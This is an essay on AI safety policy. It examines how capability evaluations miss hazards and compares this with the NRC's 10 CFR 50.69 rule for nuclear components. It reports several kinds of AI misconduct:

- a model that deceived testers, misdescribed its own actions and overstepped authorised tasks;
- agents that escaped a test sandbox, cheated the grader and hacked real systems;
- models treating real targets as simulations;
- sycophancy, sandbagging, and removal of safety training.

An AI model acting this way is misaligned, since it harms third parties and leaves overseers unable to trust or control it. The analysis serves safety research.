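In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in testing than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

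OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical and considered it safe to release with strong safeguards, so a capability threshold alone would not have stopped the release. A cyber test measures how well a model can attack a computer, not whether it will admit the attack afterwards.

Capability scores could have made the new model look better. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Suppose an agent is asked to book a meeting room and the booking system refuses. A lazy agent gives up. A more persistent one might find another room, or it might log in with a colleague's password and book the first room anyway. A test that only checks whether the meeting has a room would give full marks to the agent that used the password.

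The threshold could still have mattered indirectly. OpenAI says a model with Critical cyber capabilities needs safeguards, including a very high standard of alignment, against its own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users. If GPT-6.1 Astra had such capabilities, its tendency to exceed its authority meant that a required safeguard had failed. Jain's explanation doesn't make clear whether OpenAI applied this rule or a separate standard for releases.

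A weaker model could behave the same way without reaching any of the thresholds. For example, an accounting agent that isn't High in any category might pay an invoice without permission and then report that its user approved the payment. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no threshold that would keep this agent off the market. The damage would also be far too small to count as severe harm, even if thousands of businesses lost money.

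OpenAI has since added requirements that depend less on a hazard list. Its overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and said that a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage of training or deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to document a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI presents a full argument of this kind as an aspiration for now.

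OpenAI's monitoring has changed in a similar way. It used to focus on internal use of frontier models and on OpenAI's main training runs, which the company considered the riskiest activities. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were taking part in an evaluation. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. That is a real argument for relief, but OpenAI chooses which models to monitor by their general capability, so it doesn't have to predict which hazard will appear.

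The shelving also shows that comparisons with older models can mislead. In one set of tests without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but the improvement did not carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra. Terra, which belongs to the same 6.1 generation, was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope. A model's propensities can get worse from one version to the next, so a good result for one version does not remove the need to test the next.

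### Relief because a rival released something similar

Some relief has nothing to do with the model. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in a category if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
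- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The reasoning is similar to that behind the EU code's security exemption. If anyone can get help with a nerve agent from a rival's unfiltered model, OpenAI's filter mostly inconveniences chemists with legitimate questions. Keeping the filter might also send those chemists to the less careful company.

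This works best for misuse, because an attacker who already has one unfiltered model gains little from a second. It doesn't work for misalignment. Suppose a rival's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster on its own, and OpenAI's model would have the same, independent chance without its controls. Removing those controls would raise the yearly chance of at least one disaster from 1% to almost 2%. A strict reading of the first condition would prevent OpenAI from removing them, but the clause would be better if it applied only to safeguards against misuse.

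Safeguards could also fall step by step. If OpenAI had ten layers of protection and a rival released a comparable model with six, OpenAI could drop to seven. If another company then released one with four, OpenAI could drop to five. It would have stayed more protective than each rival but lost half its safeguards. The clause doesn't provide for restoring them if the rivals later improve their own.

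Rivals' models can influence OpenAI's decisions even without this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from those models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI is required to announce a change publicly only when it makes an adjustment under the clause, so outsiders might not know how much a competitor's release influenced an ordinary decision.

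Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include a table of capability thresholds and the stronger protections they would call for.

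Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. In Anthropic (2026), the post announcing the rewrite, the company also said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now requires a published roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which quantify the combined risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models.

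Critics saw the rewrite as the end of the policy's most important promise. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". The objection is strong, because a promise to pause matters most when a developer has the most to lose by pausing, which is when competitors are close behind. Under the new rule, Anthropic could continue in that situation, even if its evidence about the model was as worrying as before.

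Still, the old promise might not have been kept when tested. A company that expects to lose its position by pausing has a strong incentive to find its safeguards adequate, and an honest policy may be better than one that encourages this. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading developer can stop some work without waiting for its rivals, but two weeks is short, so the pauses are weak evidence of what a company would do if it had to stop for a year.

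In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause its work whenever it sees fit. That doesn't replace a duty to pause, since any company may stop its own work. A more useful change later that month gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

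## Hazards that capability evaluations have missed

Developers' frameworks usually allow lighter safeguards for a model that scores below the threshold, so it matters what such a score proves. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines this for a common kind of test, in which an evaluator sends a model many prompts and counts the harmful answers. What a low score proves depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

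Suppose a regulator thinks a model gives harmful answers to either one prompt in 100 or one in 200, and considers both rates equally likely. An evaluator sends the model 520 prompts, the number in the public test set AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^520, which is about 0.5% for the higher rate and 7% for the lower one. The regulator should then lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%.

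If the two possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the chance of a clean result is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so a clean result reduces the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. The evaluator would need about 1,400 clean prompts to halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve them once the harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000.

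Kaur compared eight existing test sets with these limits and found them adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The paper is a single-author preprint, but it builds on a statistical result from 1983. Kaur doesn't claim that dangerous answers about biological weapons are this rare, because nobody has reliably measured how often they occur.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator is testing for the right danger and that the test works. Recent cases show how either assumption can fail.

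### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company started withdrawing the update four days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it missed the problem.

None of OpenAI's usual tests before an update specifically measured sycophancy. They covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might cause, though they also covered answers about suicide and health. Expert staff also chatted with the new model, and a small number of ChatGPT users tried it.

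Sycophancy was therefore an unlisted hazard, although OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But the release process didn't require tests for either. More thorough testing of the model's hacking or biology capabilities would not have revealed the sycophancy.

The trial with users gave a misleadingly good result, probably because people often like a chatbot that agrees with them. The same preference may have helped cause the problem. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users liked it, and later called this the wrong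 decision.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns but didn't estimate how many people the GPT‑4o update harmed, so the case is better evidence of a gap in testing than of serious harm.

A rule that relaxes safeguards for models with unchanged capabilities would probably have let this update through. OpenAI's rule for derived models has this weakness, because a model can become more agreeable without becoming more capable. OpenAI discovered the problem by monitoring the model during its first weekend in use, a general safeguard that worked even though nobody had tested for this hazard.

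OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if it can't measure them precisely. The second promise is more useful against hazards that nobody has listed yet, because a sycophancy test wouldn't detect them.

### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was mainly responsible.

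OpenAI ran the test to learn what the models could do and choose suitable safeguards for their release, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It therefore turned off many of the usual protections, as developers often do in capability evaluations. It had not measured how likely the models were to attack systems outside the exercise when they got stuck, and it built an evaluation for this only after the incident.

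The agents often got stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they expected the grading program to check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version didn't check this. Breaking into another company's systems did not improve their scores.

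Both the EU code and OpenAI's governance framework list loss of control as a hazard, but OpenAI had no test for this form of it. Monitoring could have partly made up for the missing test, but OpenAI's automated monitors, which scan models' written reasoning, did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

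Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. The evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research analysed the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier weeks therefore depends much more on OpenAI itself.

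This incident is weaker evidence against relief for low-scoring models than it first appears, because the models involved were very good at hacking. A less capable model with the same propensity would probably have stayed inside the test environment. But the test could not have shown whether a model would stay within the limits set for it, and a weaker agent that doesn't can still misuse whatever access its user gives it.

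The incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

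These evaluations, too, measured whether a model could complete an attack, not whether it would stop on discovering that the target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest model, an internal research version, eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these differences, because the three models faced different situations.

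Six runs in 141,006 is roughly one in 23,500. If attacks on real systems occurred independently at that rate, a test with 520 runs would have about a 98% chance of finding none. But the rate probably understates the models' propensity to attack, because in many of the runs the model may never have encountered a real target. A smaller test that presented convincing "real" targets in a properly sealed environment would be much more informative than a larger test of hacking skill.

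### The persuasion study

OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its Preparedness Framework. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first published in June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how persuasive leading models are. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

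In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with that group.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and experience | Points gained by humans | AI's additional gain |
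|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the topics; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A typical career total of about 10,000 conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions. In those sessions, they practised against the AI model and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI models still beat them by 4.1 points.

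The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

The AI models normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models' lead over the debaters disappeared. A company that tested persuasion only with short, slow messages could truthfully report that its model was no more persuasive than a skilled human, and then sell it without those limits.

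The study shows how an evaluation can miss a hazard in the third way, through a poor test. It did not observe a company making this mistake, and the researchers found the danger without anyone having to be harmed. If a company doesn't test persuasion at all, the same ability would be an unlisted or untested hazard.

Persuasiveness also may not closely track general capability. The AI models seemed to win by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 when researchers limited them. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the factual richness of a model's answers mattered more than the model's scale. If that is right, a threshold based on training compute is a poor way to find the most persuasive models.

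### Weak elicitation

A test can also miss an ability because the evaluator didn't draw it out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR that, on certain tasks for AI agents, prompts, tools and other testing methods mattered much more than the model version. A low score for a model tested without tools is therefore weak evidence of what the same model can do in a well-designed product.

Developers know that evaluations can miss capabilities, but outsiders can't easily judge how hard they tried to find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer partial credit for promising to use fine-tuning, better prompts and groups of cooperating agents in its tests. The developer doesn't say how much computing power it will use for fine-tuning, so even an afternoon of it could satisfy the promise.

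Skilled elicitation can take much less work than a large benchmark. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response, for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But if a campaign succeeds equally often against safe and dangerous models, its failure gives no information about which kind the evaluator has, however high its success rate.

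Some researchers have trained models to hide an ability unless the user enters a password, to see whether evaluators can find it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes an earlier result in which fine-tuning such a model on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability. A developer that only tries different prompts may miss an ability that anyone with the weights could recover by fine-tuning.

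### Models that recognise a test

Adding questions to a test doesn't help much if the model realises it is being tested and decides to underperform. If a model decides this at the start of an exam and then gets 10,000 biology questions wrong, the evaluator might treat the wrong answers as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence that the model is harmless, even though they all result from one decision. Kaur makes this point mathematically and regards it as a limit on how much any combination of such tests can prove.

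The agents in the Hugging Face incident recognised the test. Some also read the published paper about it and planned their actions around the grading program they expected.

Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the malicious software would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Whether it behaved safely therefore depended on whether it could tell real systems from a test. Evaluators who see a model behave carefully in a test also need to ask whether it would be equally careful if it thought nothing was at stake.

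Adding a little random noise to a model may help detect deliberate underperformance. Noise normally lowers a model's scores, but *What Lies Beyond Perception* finds that it can raise the scores of models deliberately trained to underperform. A model that learned to underperform on its own might respond differently.

### Changes after testing

Even a good evaluation describes only the version of the model that the evaluator tested, and later changes can remove that model's safeguards. The best-known experiments on such changes date from the time of Llama 2, which Meta released for download in 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises several of them. One group removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing, and another needed only about 100 training examples to undo a model's safeguards. A third used a developer's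 fine-tuning service to remove protections from a model that wasn't available for download. Even training on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards.

These prices are now mainly of historical interest, because they show what it cost to alter models from several generations ago. But training can still change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, as it did in the 2025 update to GPT-4o, although OpenAI made those changes itself. The company's early assessment was that several adjustments, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may together have made the model sycophantic.

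Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals doesn't teach it any biology, so a capability evaluation of a version that never refuses should already reveal most of what the altered model could do. Such fine-tuning is a bigger problem for developers that rely on safeguard tests. Training on new virology data, however, could add an ability that the original model never had.

Who controls the weights also matters. If a customer misuses a fine-tuning service, the developer can detect this and cut off access. If the customer instead downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, the developer may never learn that the new version exists, and nobody has to test it before people use it. A hazard may therefore go untested in the new version even if experts tested the original thoroughly.

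### Tests that overstated the danger

Some tests make AI models look more dangerous than they are in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models did not have the usual filters for dangerous requests. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

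Four people with AI access (5.2%) completed the main sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Leading models outperform experts on biology benchmarks, so people who relied on those benchmarks would probably have expected a larger benefit. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer.

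This is good evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a novice can do something dangerous with the model. A developer that adds strong filters because of such a score may restrict honest biologists for little benefit.

But the trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI access also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

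The trial also studied novices using models from mid-2025. Trained biologists using the same models, or novices using later ones, might get much more from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A regulator could reasonably use the result to question benchmark scores, but not to declare that a new model poses no biological risk.

The persuasion experiments also overstate the lasting effect of a single conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically about ten months later, the AI models' effect on those who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the AI models' lead over them was only 1.5 points. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable. But these participants had usually spent only about 14 minutes on each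 conversation, and nobody yet knows whether daily conversations with the same chatbot would have a more lasting effect.

A capability evaluation may also overstate the risk from a finished product because evaluators remove its protections. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested models' propensity to compromise infrastructure and found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce it more than a hundredfold. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without those protections.

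### How far weak general ability limits harm

Another argument for relief, which doesn't depend on testing each hazard, is that even the worst misuse of a model that is weak overall should do limited damage. MAIAM makes this argument and concludes that the benefits of openly releasing low-capability models outweigh the risks. The staged testing that Vanschoren proposes follows similar reasoning, since testing everything could burden small developers without much benefit.

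The argument is strong for harms that require many difficult steps. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes the attack in about 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 60%. A modest lack of ability can therefore greatly reduce the risk, at least until someone fixes the model's mistakes or lets it try many times.

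The case for relaxing safeguards based on capability evaluations is weaker for harms that require little skill but reach many people. A chatbot can encourage someone's paranoid beliefs even if it is bad at chemistry, and a mediocre model with a hundred million users could do this more often than an excellent one with a thousand users.

The argument also fails for specialised biological models. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences might be unable to read English, so it would score badly on a general benchmark. It might also fall far below the EU's compute threshold. It may even be too narrow to count as a general-purpose model under the AI Act, in which case the EU code doesn't apply and the developer doesn't have to use the code's hazard list, even though that list includes biological weapons.

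Specialised biology models could help most with the tasks that chatbots do worst. In the novice trial, the general models frequently gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory protocols. Someone could use a chatbot for explanations and a specialised model for tasks the chatbot gets wrong, so testing the two separately might understate what they can do together. The trial didn't include specialised models, so how much they would help a novice is still unknown.

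MAIAM would put systems specialised for biological design in a higher tier than general-purpose systems of equal capability. The rule is crude, because a model that designs enzymes for washing powder may have no dangerous use. But it would flag models that a compute threshold or a general benchmark could miss, and a biologist could then check whether each one needs the stricter treatment.

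## Nuclear power: relaxing requirements for components when the risk model is incomplete

Nuclear regulators in the United States have already had to decide how much relief to grant when a risk assessment leaves out some hazards. In 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.69, that lets a power plant drop certain expensive requirements for parts that matter little to safety. The plant identifies these parts with the help of a mathematical model of accidents. The model doesn't have to cover fires, earthquakes or periods when the reactor is shut down, but the plant must still take them into account before it drops any requirements.

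### Why some parts get special treatment

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a plant needs pumps, valves and power supplies that work in an emergency. If cooling fails for too long, the fuel overheats and can melt. A thick containment building then has to keep the radioactive material from escaping.

Regulators originally chose a fixed set of accidents, called design basis events, and required plants to withstand them. The regulators left out some accidents they considered too improbable, such as a rupture of the reactor vessel. Equipment that a plant needs to withstand the chosen accidents counts as "safety-related".

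The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), the final rule notice, uses the term "special treatment" for requirements that go beyond normal industrial practice. If a valve needed a new motor, a chemical factory would buy a suitable one and install it. A nuclear plant might also have to prove by a qualification test that the motor survives the heat and radiation of an accident, buy it under a detailed quality assurance programme, and keep the records. The NRC often introduced such requirements because nobody could test the part directly under accident conditions.

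Sorting parts by a fixed set of accidents shows whether a plant needs a part, but not how much the part matters. Some parts classed as safety-related barely affect the chance of an accident, and some ordinary parts affect it a lot.

### The South Texas exemption

The rule grew out of a 1996 request from the operator of one plant, the South Texas Project. The operator asked to apply lighter quality assurance to safety-related parts that it had rated unimportant using its risk model, and the NRC agreed in November 1997. The operator then found that this relief helped less than it had hoped, because replacements for unimportant parts still had to meet separate special requirements for earthquakes, harsh environments and pressure equipment.

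In July 1999 the operator therefore asked for an exemption from many special treatment rules at once, and the NRC granted it in August 2001. The plant sorted its parts into four levels of risk, and the exemption covered safety-related parts in the lowest two. The NRC reviewed the sorting method in detail but did not check the result for every part.

The NRC treated this exemption as a proof of concept and turned it into a general rule, which took effect in December 2004. The rule is voluntary and applies only to reactors cooled by ordinary water, because the NRC had too little experience with other designs.

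### Four classes of equipment

The rule keeps the old division between safety-related and other equipment and adds a second, based on how much each part contributes to safety. The NRC calls the resulting classes RISC-1 to RISC-4, where RISC stands for "risk-informed safety class".

| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-significant** | RISC-1: keeps all special treatment | RISC-2: keeps its existing requirements |
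| **Low safety significance** | RISC-3: loses the listed special treatment, but must still work | RISC-4: loses any listed special treatment that applied to it |

Most of the relief goes to RISC-3, which the NRC expected to contain a large share of a plant's safety-related equipment. The sorting can also add duties, as it does for RISC-2. If the risk model assumes that an ordinary pump will work in a severe accident, the plant must have a technical basis for that assumption and monitor the pump's performance. The same applies when the model assumes that a RISC-1 part will do more than its original design required.

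A plant has to examine a whole system or structure, rather than pick out individual parts for relief, so that it accounts for everything the system does. A valve with one important function and one unimportant function stays in the higher class.

### How the risk model works

The risk model is a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often different accidents would occur. It starts with an initiating event and traces the further failures that would lead to an accident. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years, its two emergency generators then both fail one time in 1,000, and the staff then fail to restore power in time one time in ten. This sequence would melt fuel once every 100,000 years.

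Analysts can't assume that components fail independently. Contaminated fuel, for example, could stop both generators. Analysts call this a common-cause failure. If each generator fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 10,000 attempts. The possibility of contaminated fuel makes a joint failure more likely than that.

Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences gives the plant's *core damage frequency*. A second figure, the *large early release frequency*, covers accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes early. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) uses the first as a stand-in for the risk of death from cancer and the second for the risk of early death from the accident.

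Investigators of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island recommended wider use of risk models, and in 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using them more. One advantage of these models is that they can cover several failures at once, while the older rules mostly required a plant to withstand any single failure.

Under the 2004 rule, a plant's model must cover at least the accidents that begin with internal events while the reactor runs at full power. Internal events include a burst pipe inside the plant, but not fires or earthquakes, which the NRC counts as external. Outside experts must review the model against standards that the NRC has endorsed.

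### Measuring how much a part matters

The plant usually begins with two importance measures. Let *R* be the current core damage frequency, *R₀* the frequency if the part never failed, and *R₁* the frequency if it always failed.

- *Fussell-Vesely importance* is (*R* − *R₀*) / *R*, the share of the risk that involves the part's failure.
- *Risk achievement worth* is *R₁* / *R*, the factor by which risk would rise without the part.

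A part is a candidate for low significance if the first figure is below 0.005 and the second is below 2, for both core damage and large early releases.

The second measure identifies important parts that rarely fail. A reliable valve may contribute almost nothing to current risk because it nearly always works, even though its failure would be disastrous. Relaxing its requirements could make the valve less reliable, so operators need to know what would happen if it failed.

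Both measures can mislead. Two identical pumps may each look unimportant because the other can take over, although the plant needs at least one of them. The NRC suggests that plants first classify a system's functions by importance and then give its parts the same class, unless there is good reason to lower it. The model may also include quick repairs by staff, which make the equipment look less important. Plants should therefore repeat the calculation without such repairs.

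Pessimistic assumptions can mislead too, by making a component look less important than it is. Suppose a valve contributes 1% of the risk from internal events, enough to count as significant. The plant then adds a crude fire model that greatly exaggerates the danger, making the total risk five times as high. If the valve plays no part in fires, its share falls to 0.2%, and it looks unimportant on this measure. The NRC therefore wants plants to calculate importance separately for each kind of event as well as for all of them together.

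The measures produce only a first sorting, and an expert panel makes the final decision. Together, its members must know risk modelling, safety analysis, plant operation, design and the plant's systems. At least three should have worked at the plant for five years.

### How much extra risk the NRC accepts

A relaxed part may fail more often, and a plant may relax thousands of them. The plant must therefore show that the combined increase in risk is small. The NRC's definition of "small" depends on the plant's starting point:

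| Accident | Current estimate | Largest yearly increase |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | Once in 10,000 years or less often | 1 in 100,000 |
| Core damage | More than once in 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million |
| Large early release | Once in 100,000 years or less often | 1 in 1 million |
| Large early release | More than once in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 million |

If a plant's risk may be considerably above the dividing line, the NRC expects it to look for ways to reduce that risk and will probably reject an application that doesn't. The limit applies to the combined risk increase from all relaxed parts, even if the plant relaxes different systems years apart. The limit for a "small" increase is still fairly generous for a safe plant. A plant with an estimated core damage frequency of once in 50,000 years could increase its risk by half.

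To estimate the increase in risk, a plant can raise the failure rates of all its RISC-3 parts in the model and recalculate. It is hard to choose how much to raise them because, as the NRC admits, the effect of a particular change in treatment on reliability is hard to predict. The NRC does not let a plant simply pick a number, because the effects may be uneven. For example, if a plant stopped lubricating certain pumps, they could deteriorate enough to add more risk than if every part with relaxed requirements became a few percent less reliable.

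### Hazards outside the model

The rule requires the plant to consider internal and external events in every operating mode, including those "not modeled in the plant-specific PRA" (probabilistic risk assessment). Shutdown needs separate attention because workers may have taken some equipment apart for maintenance, so the plant may depend on parts that hardly matter at full power.

In 2004 few plants had complete risk models of fires, earthquakes and shutdown. The NRC let plants without them use other methods, including analyses of how much margin a plant has against an earthquake. But it required those methods to err towards classing parts as significant, which keeps their special treatment in place. A plant that builds a proper model can usually relax requirements for more parts. AI rules could sensibly adopt this default, because it places the burden of missing evidence on the developer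 or operator rather than the public.

If the expert panel can't agree about a part, the part counts as significant. The plant must also justify its claim that events and operating modes without a model add little risk, using either a bounding analysis, which calculates the worst plausible effect, or a qualitative argument.

The panel must also preserve *defence in depth*, the principle that safety should never depend on a single barrier. A part that scores low in the model may still count as significant because it supports one of the few remaining barriers. The NRC pays particular attention to the containment building, which has to work if everything meant to prevent an accident has failed. Defence in depth offers some protection even against accidents the analysts did not foresee.

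The detailed method comes from a guideline called NEI 00-04, written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Biro, Circle and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report*, list its eight steps:

1. Gather information about the plant.
2. Analyse the system and what it does.
3. Assess how much each component matters.
4. Check defence in depth.
5. Give each function a preliminary class.
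6. Estimate the effect of less reliable parts on risk.
7. Have the expert panel review and approve the results.
8. Assign the final classes.

NEI tells plants to expect a normal NRC review if they follow its guideline and a more involved one if they propose other methods. Plants can still propose alternatives for particular hazards. When the NRC questioned the Farley plant's application in 2021, the plant's operator, SNC, sent a research report on other ways to address earthquake risk under the rule.

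The NRC set conditions on the industry's guideline and described an acceptable method in *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). The NRC issued it "for trial use" because it expected real applications to reveal problems. The same version was still current in June 2025, when the NRC reviewed it and noted issues for future consideration.

The method depends on the panel thinking of the right things. Before the rule was final, several plants tried the method on a few systems while NRC staff watched. At every trial, the NRC noted that the panel needed to consider how the plant would remove heat from the containment building over the long term. Several groups of experienced engineers needed the same reminder, which is a good reason for an outsider to review the method before a plant uses it.

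### A pump that matters only after a fire

Suppose a plant has a safety-related backup pump that fails one time in 100 when needed. In the internal-events model, the plant has to rely on this pump alone once in 200,000 years, because its main pumps rarely all fail. The pump's failure therefore causes core damage once in 20 million years, compared with once in 50,000 years for all internal events combined.

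But the power cables for all the main pumps run through the same room. A serious fire is expected there once in 1,000 years, and it would leave only the backup pump, whose cables take another route. If the backup pump failed too, the fuel would melt. A fire in this room would lead to melted fuel about once in 100,000 years, and all other fires together would do so about as often.

The plant wants to relax the pump's requirements and assumes that it would then fail three times in 100 attempts. With these invented figures, the calculations are:

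| | Internal events | Fire | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Risk achievement worth | 1.25 | About 50 | 2 |
| Added core damage per year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 for all relaxed parts |

If the risk model counts only internal events, the pump passes both tests, and relaxing its requirements would use only 1% of the plant's allowance for added risk. But the pump is one of the most important parts in the plant after a fire, and once the model includes fires, the same change would use twice the allowance.

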